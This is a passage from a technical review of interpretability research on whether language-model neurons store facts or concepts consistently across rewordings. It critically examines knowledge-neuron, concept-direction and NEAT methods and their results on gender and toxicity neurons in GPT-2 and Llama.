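- "Ireland's capital is": 1, 5, 6, 7
- "The capital city of Ireland is": 2, 8, 9, 10

Two of the ten neurons, 1 and 2, appear twice, so the score is 0.2. A stricter version, which counts only neurons selected on every rewording, would give 0. Chen and colleagues preferred the lenient version because it allows for errors in the attribution method. With only two rewordings, both versions equal the Jaccard index.

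They called a fact consistent if it scored above 0.1 and inconsistent if it scored below. The fact in the example therefore counts as consistent, although eight of its ten neurons appear for a single wording. They also tried a second cutoff, Otsu's threshold, which an algorithm places where it best separates the scores into two groups. The table gives the share of inconsistent facts under both cutoffs:

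| Model | Cutoff | Integrated gradients | Sequential version | Architecture-adapted version | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | Otsu, about 0.15 | 59% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 0.10 | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Otsu, about 0.17 | 79% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 0.10 | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Otsu, about 0.08 | 77% | 79% | 76% | 70% |

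The first method is the one Dai and colleagues used. The sequential version, which Joseph Enguehard designed for scoring input words, masks one word of the prompt at a time. The architecture-adapted version comes from *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, an earlier paper by the same group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023). It raises each activation from its value on a prompt with one word blanked out, rather than from zero. All three methods are forms of integrated gradients, so their agreement shows that the result isn't a quirk of one version, but they could still share a weakness.

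The headline figure of 77% depends on the cutoff, as the table shows. Chen and colleagues varied the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.80 and found some inconsistent facts at every value. This supports the claim that such facts exist, but not any particular estimate of their share. They also report a very large statistical difference between the two groups' scores, which was bound to happen because they used those scores to form the groups.

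The average scores are more informative. Consistent facts average only 0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model, method and cutoff, and inconsistent facts average 0.03 to 0.07. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average over all facts, which removes the effect of the cutoff. For plain integrated gradients, this average is about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 in LLaMA3-8b. So in all three models, most selected neurons appear for only one wording.

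A fact can score low even if some neurons are selected for every rewording. Suppose a fact has nine rewordings, with three neurons selected for all of them and five stray neurons selected for each one alone. The score is 3/48, or 0.06, and the fact counts as inconsistent. Dai and colleagues' refinement step would have removed the strays, but Chen and colleagues scored the sets without it. Strays may also explain part of the difference between models, since a larger model has more neurons that could be selected as strays.

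### Erasing the neurons of one wording

A stable core would show up in a test of effects. If three neurons did the work on every rewording, erasing the neurons found on one of them would damage the answers to all. Chen and colleagues ran this test by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. They erased either the neurons of a single rewording, the source question, or the union of the neurons from all rewordings of the fact. Afterwards they checked whether the model still gave the right answer to the source question and to the other rewordings, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The results for LLaMA3-8b were:

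| Facts | Neurons erased | Source question missed | Rewordings missed | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording made the model miss about a third of the source questions but almost none of the rewordings. For consistent facts, it missed both about equally often. The other two models show the same contrast. On inconsistent facts, GPT-2 missed 50% of source questions and 9% of rewordings, and LLaMA2-7b missed 36% and 11%.

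In a second test, they tried to change the answer instead of removing it, using an edit like the one Dai and colleagues made to single facts. On LLaMA3-8b, the new answer appeared for 29% of source questions and 8% of rewordings when the fact was inconsistent, and for 30% of source questions and 29% of rewordings when it was consistent.

This transfer is better evidence than the overlap figures, because stray neurons cannot produce it. It also shows that transfer requires little overlap. The consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b have an average overlap score of 0.16, yet the damage transferred in full. Either the few shared neurons account for most of the effect, or the unshared ones can substitute for each other.

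However, the erasure did little damage to the source question, which LLaMA3-8b still answered correctly for about two thirds of the facts. The tables give no scores for the unedited model, so it may have already gotten some of the missed questions wrong before the erasure. Even with the neurons for every wording erased, it correctly answered 64% of the source questions on inconsistent facts. The model can evidently also reach the answer through attention or through neurons that the method didn't select.

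Erasing the union raised the share of missed rewordings from 4% to 40%. This could be because each wording has its own neurons, but it could also be the result of general damage. Perplexity more than doubled, and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 90% to 50% (the paper's text gives the starting point as 80%). The 50% of unrelated answers that changed is higher than the 40% of rewordings missed, though the two measures are not strictly comparable, because a change from one wrong answer to another also counts on unrelated questions. An inconsistent fact also has a larger union by construction, and the experiment did not erase a random set of equal size for comparison. The case is somewhat better in GPT-2, which missed 60% of rewordings and changed 30% of its unrelated answers.

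Erasure can also make neurons appear to store a fact when they do not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, chose between two answers to questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing. The neurons helped the model answer this type of question without carrying information about the particular country.

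Some of the transfer for consistent facts may come from neurons of that kind. If so, erasing the neurons for consistent facts should change more answers to unrelated questions than erasing those for inconsistent facts. In LLaMA3-8b, the figures were 17% and 10%. The gap was 4 percentage points in GPT-2 and only 1 in LLaMA2-7b. Resampling the activations from other facts, as in the Qwen experiment, would test this more directly.

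### The proposed role of attention

The first of query localization's two parts is that each question has its own neurons. Besides the erasure results, Chen and colleagues support this with an experiment in which they suppressed or amplified one of five sets of neurons while the model read a question: the question's own neurons, those found for any of its rewordings, those found for more than one rewording, those found for all of them, or random neurons. The question's own neurons had a strong effect on the probability of the answer for every kind of fact. For inconsistent facts, the sets taken from rewordings had much less effect, and the neurons common to all the rewordings had especially little.

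The common set's weak effect is hard to interpret, because the set may contain few or no neurons for a fact with little overlap. The set of neurons that appeared more than once is a fairer test. It resembles a pooled selection, and it isn't biased towards the question under test, which did not contribute to it. Its effect was also considerably smaller than that of the question's own neurons.

The second part explains how the right neurons become active. According to Chen and colleagues, attention delivers different information to the feed-forward blocks for two wordings of the same fact, and this activates different neurons.

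To test this, Chen and colleagues added up the attention that each token position received in each attention head. They used the term "knowledge synapses" for positions whose total exceeded 0.3 times the average. Suppressing the attention scores at these positions sharply lowered the activations of the question's own neurons and the probability of the right answer. The activations of random neurons and of neurons found using other rewordings of the question barely changed. Amplifying the scores had a smaller effect on the answer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to saturation, meaning that attention had already selected the right neurons.

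The experiment shows that the selected neurons depend on attention for their input, but this would also be true under the older view, because a fixed set of neurons that stored a fact would still need attention to bring the country's name to the right position. The criterion for choosing attention positions does not depend on the fact, and because its threshold is below the average, it can include a large share of the sentence. Neurons that belong to other rewordings were already not very active on this question, so their activity had less room to fall.

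A sharper test would copy the attention pattern from one wording to another and check whether the first wording's neurons become active. The reported effects were also similar for consistent and inconsistent facts, so attention alone doesn't explain why some facts keep the same neurons across wordings and others don't.

### Rewarding neurons that are steady across wordings

Chen and colleagues used their findings to build a new selection rule, the consistency-aware score. For each neuron, it combines the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its scores over all rewordings of a fact:

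consistency-aware score = 0.7μ − 0.3σ

They kept neurons that reach more than 0.3 times the highest value. With two sentences, the penalty for uneven scores is mild. A neuron that scores 2 on one sentence and 0 on the other gets 0.4, and a neuron that scores 1 on both gets 0.7. If 0.7 is the highest value, the cutoff is 0.21, so both pass. The rule becomes stricter with more rewordings. Suppose the best neuron has the same score on all nine rewordings, and another neuron matches it on some and scores zero on the rest. The second neuron must match it on at least five to pass. That is close to a majority vote, and slightly more lenient than the 70% Dai and colleagues began with.

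The table compares the three selections for inconsistent facts in the erasure test:

| Neurons erased | GPT-2: rewordings missed | GPT-2: perplexity rise | LLaMA2-7b: rewordings missed | LLaMA2-7b: perplexity rise | LLaMA3-8b: rewordings missed | LLaMA3-8b: perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording's | 9% | 6% | 11% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| All wordings' | 60% | 202% | 45% | 150% | 40% | 105% |
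| Highest consistency-aware scores | 40% | 10% | 35% | 6% | 30% | 9% |

The new rule achieves most of the effect of erasing the union, with a small fraction of the increase in perplexity. In LLaMA3-8b, 88% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, almost as many as after erasing one wording's neurons. The average of the three success measures (source question, rewordings and unrelated questions) was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for one wording's neurons and 0.42 for the union. For consistent facts the rule made little difference, with an average of 0.48 compared with 0.47 and 0.49.

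Chen and colleagues present these results as support for query localization, but they fit the case for pooling at least as well. If the neurons belonged to the wording, averaging over wordings should find few useful ones. But in LLaMA3-8b, erasing the pooled selection for inconsistent facts affected as many rewordings as erasing one wording's neurons did for consistent facts. One explanation is that some neurons contribute moderately on every wording. Such a neuron can rank near the top on average even if a few specialised neurons score higher on each prompt and push it below the cutoff. Another is that the mild penalty lets in neurons that are strong on only a few wordings, which would make the selection a smaller version of the union. Counting how many erased neurons score well on most rewordings would help distinguish these explanations.

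The comparison also favours the new rule, which uses all of a fact's rewordings, while the single-wording selection uses only one. Chen and colleagues then measure success on rewordings the rule has already used, so part of the 30% may not carry over to new ones.

They also tried the rule on 100 facts edited one after another in LLaMA3-8b, repeating the experiment five times. Success on rewordings averaged 0.41 with the new rule and 0.08 with the neurons of a single wording. However, the new rule's edits were less specific, with only 39% of unrelated answers staying the same, compared with 48% under the old rule.

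### Patterns of words or stored facts

The same results would make sense if the neurons had never stored facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that feed-forward neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities about which words appear together. Such a neuron would depend on the wording. They call the view that neurons store facts "at best, an oversimplification".

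Their main evidence is that Dai and colleagues' procedure works just as well on grammar. They applied it to BERT with phrases such as "those horses", in which the determiner must agree with the noun. For each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, they put the phrase into 1,000 sentences and searched for neurons that recurred. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Suppressing it also made other plural words less likely, such as "two" and "several", which the search had not included.

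So a neuron can be very stable across sentences, at least when it encodes something as regular as a plural. But suppressing this one also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to occur with plurals but can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects word frequencies, not a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons also had little effect on BERT's choices, overturning at most 5.2% of its answers across four tests of agreement. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

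They found a similar dependence on wording with ROME, an editing method that rewrites a feed-forward weight matrix instead of selecting neurons. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The edits succeeded on the original sentence in at least 96% of cases but did much worse on reversed sentences and synonyms.

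Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the scores are across prompts without any cutoff. They scaled the list of neuron scores for each prompt to length 1, placed the n lists side by side in a matrix and computed its largest singular value, σ₁:

similarity = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The measure is 1 if all prompts have proportional scores and 0 if no two have anything in common. For two prompts, it equals the absolute cosine between their lists of scores. Averaged over 34 ParaRel relations, it is about 0.52 for BERT, 0.55 for GPT-2 and 0.46 for LLaMA-2. Individual relations range from 0.16 to 0.87.

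These values seem far higher than the consistency scores of about 0.1 that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. However, the similarity depends mostly on a few strong neurons, while the consistency score weights all selected neurons equally. Both results can hold if different wordings share their strongest neurons but differ in many weaker ones.

Neither measure comes with a baseline for prompts about unrelated facts. *Darkness Visible* reports a rerun of Dai and colleagues' scoring on 20 prompts with answers as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter", in a single layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons like these would raise the overlap between any two prompts, so a baseline would be useful.

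Four of the eight neurons (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) have the same layer and index as neurons that Niu and colleagues had linked to grammar in GPT-2. Three of those were associated with masculine pronouns and one with singular verbs. This suggests that both studies found the same general-purpose neurons.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. This is odd, because zeroing neurons with high positive scores should lower that probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons, or a ranking that ignores the sign of the scores, could explain the rise. The test is also small, with only 20 prompts and one layer.

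### Changing the language

In the 2023 paper that introduced the architecture-adapted method, Chen and colleagues found neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT that were selected for the same fact in every language they tested. Editing these neurons, they report, changed the fact across languages more successfully than existing methods did. Neurons tied to the wording should rarely be shared across languages, because translation changes the wording more than any paraphrase does. This doesn't contradict their later finding, since a fact can have a few neurons that every language shares and many more that change from one English sentence to the next.

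The same paper reports evidence of interchangeable neurons, which could lower the overlap between wordings even if the neurons selected for each wording also affected the answer under the others. Chen and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone had little effect but suppressing both lowered the answer's probability considerably. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons and conclude that different neurons can store the same fact. Similarly, in the Qwen experiment on capitals, many different subsets of the 12 neurons could produce half the total effect, and for eight of the ten questions some of those subsets had no neuron in common.

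Transfer across languages is easier to find for whole relations, such as the link between a company and its headquarters. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deactivating 3,000 neurons per relation, selected from English prompts alone, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same relation in nearly all of five other languages (German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese). Each set is hundreds of times larger than Dai and colleagues' handful per fact and was chosen to cover many facts at once. The result therefore shows that neurons for a relation can generalise, but not that neurons for a single fact do.

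In some models, the form of the text still affects how neurons respond. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) compares how strongly neurons in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, respond to the same concept in different languages. The responses were most alike for related languages with a common script, such as Hindi and Marathi, and less alike among languages that use the Latin alphabet, whereas a purely conceptual neuron would respond equally well in any script.

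The position at which researchers look for neurons may explain some of the disagreement. Yona and colleagues searched at the last token of the entity's name. They tested their neurons on aliases, acronyms, misspellings and other languages, and link the neurons' robustness to a single internal representation of the entity. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT produces the answer and the surrounding phrase has more influence. Perhaps the neurons that recognise Ireland stay the same while those that help to output "Dublin" vary with the sentence. Running the consistency test at both positions would show whether this is true.

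### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Chen's group has since moved away from neurons. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared them with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion parameters). Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and may involve many neurons. Removing the features that were most active on a ParaRel question lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing the knowledge neurons. A single feature had about three times the effect of a single neuron. The neurons also stayed active on facts from unrelated relations, while the features were mostly inactive on them.

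They report that the effect of erasing features carries over to rewordings better than the effect of erasing neurons. If that holds up, the dependence on wording comes partly from describing the model one neuron at a time. A fact could have a stable direction even though the neurons that contribute most to it differ between sentences.

The comparison favours features in one respect. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. A reconstruction is never exact, so some of the fall in the answer's probability may come from the replacement itself. Measuring that probability after a reconstruction with no feature removed would show how much.

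## The case for finding neurons from one global concept direction

If a concept has a stable direction in activation space but the neurons behind it change from sentence to sentence, it may make sense to start with the direction. A researcher would average activations from many sentences into one vector, then identify the neurons that matter for that vector, so that no single sentence could determine the selection. Kavuri and colleagues based NEAT on this idea, but researchers had worked with concept directions for years before it.

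### Directions before NEAT

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector for image classifiers. To find a vector for "striped", they collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations of one layer. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary that the classifier draws. They then measure how much a small step along v would raise the classifier's score for a class such as zebra:

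sensitivity on image x = (gradient of the zebra score at x) · v

Kim and colleagues use one global direction, but they compute the sensitivity to it separately on each image. The final result is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

They also warn that even a random set of images yields a vector. They therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if the resulting shares differ significantly from 0.5.

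Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a direction to find neurons in GPT-2 medium. They represented each of 561,808 online comments by the average of its tokens' last-layer vectors. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages, which separated toxic comments from the rest with 94% accuracy. They kept the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed closest to the direction of the classifier's weights. One of them promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

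This selection method compares fixed vectors and doesn't measure a neuron's activation on any sentence, so it can't overfit to one, but it also doesn't show whether a neuron is ever active. To test the vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted one at a time from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 provocative prompts. Subtracting the classifier's direction lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's output vector lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. However, they subtracted the vector whether or not the neuron had fired, so the test measures the effect of the direction and provides little evidence about the neuron itself.

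A follow-up study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), tested the toxic neurons and the toxic direction separately. It examined four models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that had made them less toxic. Lee and colleagues had attributed this effect to a drop in the activations of the toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons best aligned with the toxic direction in each original model and set their activations to their average values after training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Subtracting the direction itself from the last layer achieved 50% to 94% of it, by the scores they report. DPO had changed the activations of neurons throughout the network, moving about half of them away from the toxic direction and half towards it.

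A direction can change a model's behaviour even when the neurons most aligned with it account for little of that change. This matters for NEAT because it starts from a vector for the whole concept but ends with about ten neurons.

### How NEAT selects neurons

Kavuri and colleagues tested NEAT on GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. For a single concept, such as hate, the method has six steps:

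1. Run the model on N sentences that express the concept. They used 2,000.
2. Average the last-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence, which gives rᵢ for sentence i, and then average over the sentences to get the concept vector c.
3. Feed c into the model as if it were the embedding of a single input token, and record the vectors that result at every layer.
4. At each layer, take the residual stream after the feed-forward block, o, and compute what it would be without neuron j.
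5. Send both versions directly through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get two sets of token probabilities, p and pⱼ.
6. Score the neuron by how much its removal changes the probabilities of a list W of words chosen to represent the concept, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

In symbols:

c = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

o without neuron j = o − aⱼvⱼ

score of neuron j = sum over w in W of |log pⱼ(w) − log p(w)|

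The last formula resembles Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability increase, but NEAT removes a neuron instead of adding one. It also measures the change for a list of words, on an input that represents 2,000 sentences.

For gender, Kavuri and colleagues used two concepts. They took short biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios, labelled each profession by hand as stereotypically male or female, and built one vector from 2,000 male-stereotyped examples and another from 2,000 female-stereotyped ones. They also drew up a list of male words, such as "he", "father" and "king", and a matching list of female words. Writing Δ(w) for the change in the log probability of w, they score a neuron on the male vector by:

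male score = (sum of |Δ(w)| over male words) − (sum of |Δ(w)| over female words)

A neuron's score on the female vector is its female sum minus its male sum. Suppose each list has ten words. If removing a neuron changes every male word by 0.6 and every female word by 0.1, its male score is 6 − 1 = 5. If removing it changes all twenty words by 0.6, its score is 0.

### What the single vector saves

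GPT-2 large has 5,120 neurons in each of its 36 layers, or 184,320 neurons. Switching off each neuron on each of 2,000 sentences would take about 369 million forward passes. Using one concept vector reduces this to 184,320. Kavuri and colleagues describe this as a reduction from O(n × m) forward passes to O(n), where n is the number of neurons and m the number of sentences. Strictly, the total is n + m, because the model must also read the 2,000 sentences to build the vector, which adds about 1%.

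The claim understates NEAT's efficiency in one respect. Because NEAT skips the layers after the neuron it removes, it doesn't need a new run for each neuron. One run on c supplies every activation and every residual-stream vector. For each of the 184,320 neurons, the only remaining work is a subtraction, the final normalisation and multiplication by the output matrix. In their introduction, Kavuri and colleagues do mention probing all neurons in a single pass.

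But the figure of n × m passes is for exact ablation, which few researchers use to score neurons on many sentences. For 2,000 sentences, gradient times activation would take 4,000 passes, and Yu and Ananiadou's score would take 2,000. Their score also uses the output matrix once for every neuron and sentence, and NEAT reduces the number of those uses by a factor of 2,000.

The saving also depends on how many sentences the alternative would use. Dai and colleagues pooled about nine prompts per fact, so the saving there would be about ninefold.

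### The score of an average input

The saving comes from reversing the order of two operations. Pooling averages the scores, while NEAT averages the sentences and scores the neuron once:

pooled score = average of S(n, x) over the sentences

NEAT's score = S(n, average of the sentences)

The two agree if the score is a linear function of the input. A neuron's activation is not linear, because the neuron is silent below a threshold. In the example below, two neurons with ReLU activations receive these inputs on two sentences:

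| Neuron | Input on sentence 1 | Input on sentence 2 | Average activation | Activation at the average input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Q | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

P fires strongly on the first sentence and is silent on the second. Its average activation is 1.5, the higher of the two. At the average input, which is 0, it does nothing, so removing it there changes nothing and its score is zero. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, but it gives nearly the same values here.)

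A neuron can also be inactive at the mean input when its positive and negative inputs don't cancel exactly. For example, a neuron that receives +3 on one sentence in ten and −1 on the other nine has an average activation of 0.3, but its average input is −0.6, which gives an activation of zero. Any neuron that responds to only one kind of hateful sentence, such as religious insults, could be missed this way. If a neuron is active on every sentence, its activation at the mean input equals its average activation.

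A global method should favour neurons that work on every sentence, but averaging the inputs doesn't distinguish a neuron that is active on all hateful sentences from one that is active on all text.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, traced how Llama-7B continues "The guard is a" with "man" and "The nurse is a" with "woman". One unit in an attention head of layer 18 had an activation of 0.38 on the first sentence and −0.41 on the second, and the sign determined which gender it promoted. These activations nearly cancel when averaged, giving −0.015, so a single vector for "gendered professions" would probably miss the unit. Kavuri and colleagues avoid this cancellation by building separate male and female vectors, but they use one vector for hate.

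The opposite error can also occur in a real network. NEAT averages last-layer vectors, not the inputs to each neuron, and passes the average through 36 layers again. Suppose a value h in the residual stream is +3 on one sentence and −3 on the other, and earlier neurons give a later neuron the input 1 − |h|. The later neuron receives −2 on both sentences and fires on neither. At the average, h is 0 and the neuron's input is +1, so it fires on a vector that corresponds to no sentence.

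NEAT's scoring steps also work on the vector rᵢ of one sentence, so a researcher could measure how many neurons the early averaging loses or adds. They would score the neurons on a few hundred such vectors, average the scores, and compare the resulting ranking with the one from c. This would take little compute.

### Is the average vector a sensible input?

NEAT feeds a last-layer vector into the first layer, which received only token embeddings during training. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, so a last-layer vector that predicts a word tends to point towards that word's embedding. This makes the method easier to justify for GPT-2 than for Llama-7B and many other models, which use separate matrices.

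The vector is also the model's only input token, so neurons that depend on the relation between two words (an insult and its target, for instance) may stay inactive. And because the vector is the first token, it may activate neurons that respond to the start of a text regardless of its topic. Yu and Ananiadou found such neurons in the early layers of Llama-7B, which prepends a special start token to every input. GPT-2 large has no such token by default, so one would have to test whether it has similar neurons.

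Kavuri and colleagues build the vector for hate without counterexamples, whereas Kim and colleagues contrast striped images with random ones. The hate vector is an average, so it also includes whatever hateful Wikipedia comments share with other comments, and perhaps with English text in general. Subtracting the average of ordinary comments would remove most of this. In the gender version, the contrast comes from the two word lists rather than the vectors. Both vectors are averages of biographies and could be very similar, in which case the word lists would mostly determine which neurons the search finds. Repeating the search with the same word lists and a vector built from unrelated text would show how much the concept vector adds. Kavuri and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

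Skipping the later layers limits what the score can detect. The neurons that first responded to "nurse" and "guard" in Llama-7B were in layers 11 and 14, and they worked mainly by activating later ones, including the one in layer 18. A method that projects the output of layer 11 directly onto the vocabulary measures only the neuron's direct contribution to the output words.

### Absolute changes and general-purpose neurons

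In the hate version, the score adds up absolute changes, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words ranks as high as one that promotes them. The total can also be large for a neuron unrelated to hate, because all token probabilities must sum to 1. If removing a neuron makes the model much more confident of "the", every other word becomes less likely. If the list has 20 words and the log probability of each drops by 0.5, this neuron would score 10, while a neuron that specifically raises the log probability of three slurs by 2 each would score only 6.

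Subtracting one list from the other largely solves this for gender, since a change that affects all words equally cancels if the lists are equally long. The absolute values still hide the sign, so a neuron that suppresses "he" can have the same male score as one that promotes it, although switching them off would have opposite effects.

A search for neurons tied to one concept can also select general-purpose neurons, and removing those can badly damage a model's other abilities. Yu and Ananiadou's search for gender neurons in Llama-7B also found neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2, which are active at the start token. Setting just these two to zero lowered accuracy on a reading test from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. When the model computed "3+5=", removing them changed the activations of number-related neurons in later layers, and the answer changed from 8 to 1.

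These two neurons still ranked in the top ten when Yu and Ananiadou averaged the scores over 1,000 sentences about gender stereotypes.

Their remedy combines per-example scores with information about where each neuron acts. They first shortlisted 150 feed-forward and attention units and excluded those that act at the start token. They then switched off each remaining candidate, measured the effect on gender sentences and arithmetic, and discarded any whose removal damaged the arithmetic. Changing the final 50 in Llama-7B had almost no effect on any of their four general tests. NEAT has no comparable filter, although measuring perplexity with each selected neuron switched off would be a first step that takes little compute.

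### Predicting gender in biographies

To test the gender neurons, Kavuri and colleagues gave GPT-2 large biographies from the test portion of Bias in Bios. After each biography, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to masculine tokens as the next token, did the same for feminine tokens, and took the larger total as the model's answer. They then switched off the top male or female neurons in increasing numbers:

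| Neurons off | Male neurons off: accuracy on men | Male neurons off: accuracy on women | Female neurons off: accuracy on men | Female neurons off: accuracy on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.37% | 95.08% | 98.37% | 95.08% |
| 1 | 69.20% | 98.56% | 97.64% | 13.93% |
| 3 | 11.85% | 99.09% | 96.15% | 4.31% |
| 11 | 5.00% | 99.21% | 96.52% | 2.90% |

These are large effects from very few neurons, and they carry over to biographies that were not used to select the neurons. Turning off one female neuron made the model label most women as men. General damage would not easily produce this pattern, because it should lower accuracy for both genders, and turning off the male neurons raised accuracy on women.

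Kavuri and colleagues report no results for random neurons here, and they compare NEAT with per-example methods only on hate speech. The table therefore can't show that a global vector finds better gender neurons than single sentences would. A score computed on "The nurse is a" might even find the same ones.

These results don't establish what the neurons represent. The selection method picks neurons that change male words more than female words, or the reverse, and the test measures which of two such groups of words the model prefers. Neurons that simply promote "he" or "she" would pass both. The test also doesn't depend on stereotypes. Before any change, the model was right about the gender of at least 95% of the people, so the biographies evidently reveal it. A model that calls 95% of the men women is therefore making errors rather than showing less bias.

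Kavuri and colleagues reach a similar view in an appendix, where they switched off clusters of neurons with similar activations on the concept vector. Accuracy fell for both genders, and they conclude that these neurons connect gender with pronouns rather than merely storing gender bias. The smallest accuracy gap between men and women, 2.2 percentage points, came from switching off a cluster that left the model right about only 43% of the men and 41% of the women. The original model had a gap of 3.3 points but was far more accurate.

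Some of the reported numbers don't fit the description of the test. Kavuri and colleagues say they sampled 400 biographies, but some accuracies differ by only 0.02 percentage points between rows, which is impossible with so few biographies. The sample was probably larger, or the figures are averages over several samples. In the clustering experiment, accuracy after the intervention on the largest cluster was 16.8% on men and 9.7% on women. The scoring rule always picks one gender, so a model that ignored the text would get accuracies that add up to 100%. Either the damaged model usually named the wrong gender or the scoring differed from the stated rule.

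### Why a score near 50% can mislead

The final experiment does concern stereotypes. It uses IndiBias (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in the group they mention, such as "He was excited about his big football game tomorrow" and the same sentence about a woman. Bias is measured by how often a model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability. Sahoo and colleagues count 50% as unbiased.

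GPT-2 large started at 61.3%. Kavuri and colleagues found that the preference fell as they switched off more neurons:

| Neurons off | Stereotypical sentence preferred, of 561 pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| 1 male | 55.4% |
| 11 male | 50.3% |
| 1 female | 57.0% |
| 11 female | 50.1% |
| 1 male and 1 female | 50.6% |

They call the last setting the most balanced, although the two settings with 11 neurons come closer to 50%. With 561 pairs, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish these three results. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the overall fall of 11 points.

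However, a model would also score about 50% if it could no longer tell the two sentences apart, or if it always preferred one gender. If switching off the male neurons makes the model prefer "she" in every pair, it will choose the stereotype whenever the stereotype is about women and reject it whenever it is about men, which gives a score of exactly 50% when there are equal numbers of each. Given the biography results, such a one-sided preference is a serious possibility for the gender pairs.

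At least 314 of the 561 IndiBias pairs in NEAT's evaluation must concern something other than gender, such as poverty, age or disability. Sahoo and colleagues built IndiBias by adapting 542 pairs from CrowS-Pairs, an American dataset, and adding 258 about religion and caste. Of the adapted pairs, 45.6%, or about 247, concern gender.

This makes it harder to explain the fall as a removal of gender bias. With 11 male neurons off, the model preferred the stereotype in 282 pairs instead of 344, a net change of 62. If gender pairs started at the overall rate of 61.3% and only they changed, their rate must have dropped to about 36%, which is a clear preference for anti-stereotypes. Otherwise, switching off gender neurons also changed the model's preferences about caste, poverty or age, which would suggest a broader disturbance. Sahoo and colleagues report their results by category, and doing the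 same here would show which explanation is right.

The experiments on Llama-7B confirm that damage can look like an improvement. Yu and Ananiadou used StereoSet, a benchmark that adds a nonsensical sentence to each pair so that its score can penalise a broken model:

StereoSet score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to the nonsensical one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A perfect model scores 100, and one that chooses at random scores 50. Llama-7B's score rose from 58.5 to 70.4 after Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 50 neurons chosen by their own earlier attribution method, so the model was apparently much less biased. But its accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 2.0% on arithmetic, and from 70.7% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing, on a set of science questions. With the neurons that passed their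 filter, the score rose only to 61.6, but accuracy was 52.0% on arithmetic and 70.5% on the science questions.

IndiBias has no nonsensical sentences, so its percentage lacks even this partial safeguard. Kavuri and colleagues also don't report the edited GPT-2 large's perplexity or its accuracy on unrelated tasks. Both would be easy to measure and would show whether the edit that lowered the percentage to 50% also reduced the model's general ability.

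## What the direct comparison of per-example and global neurons shows

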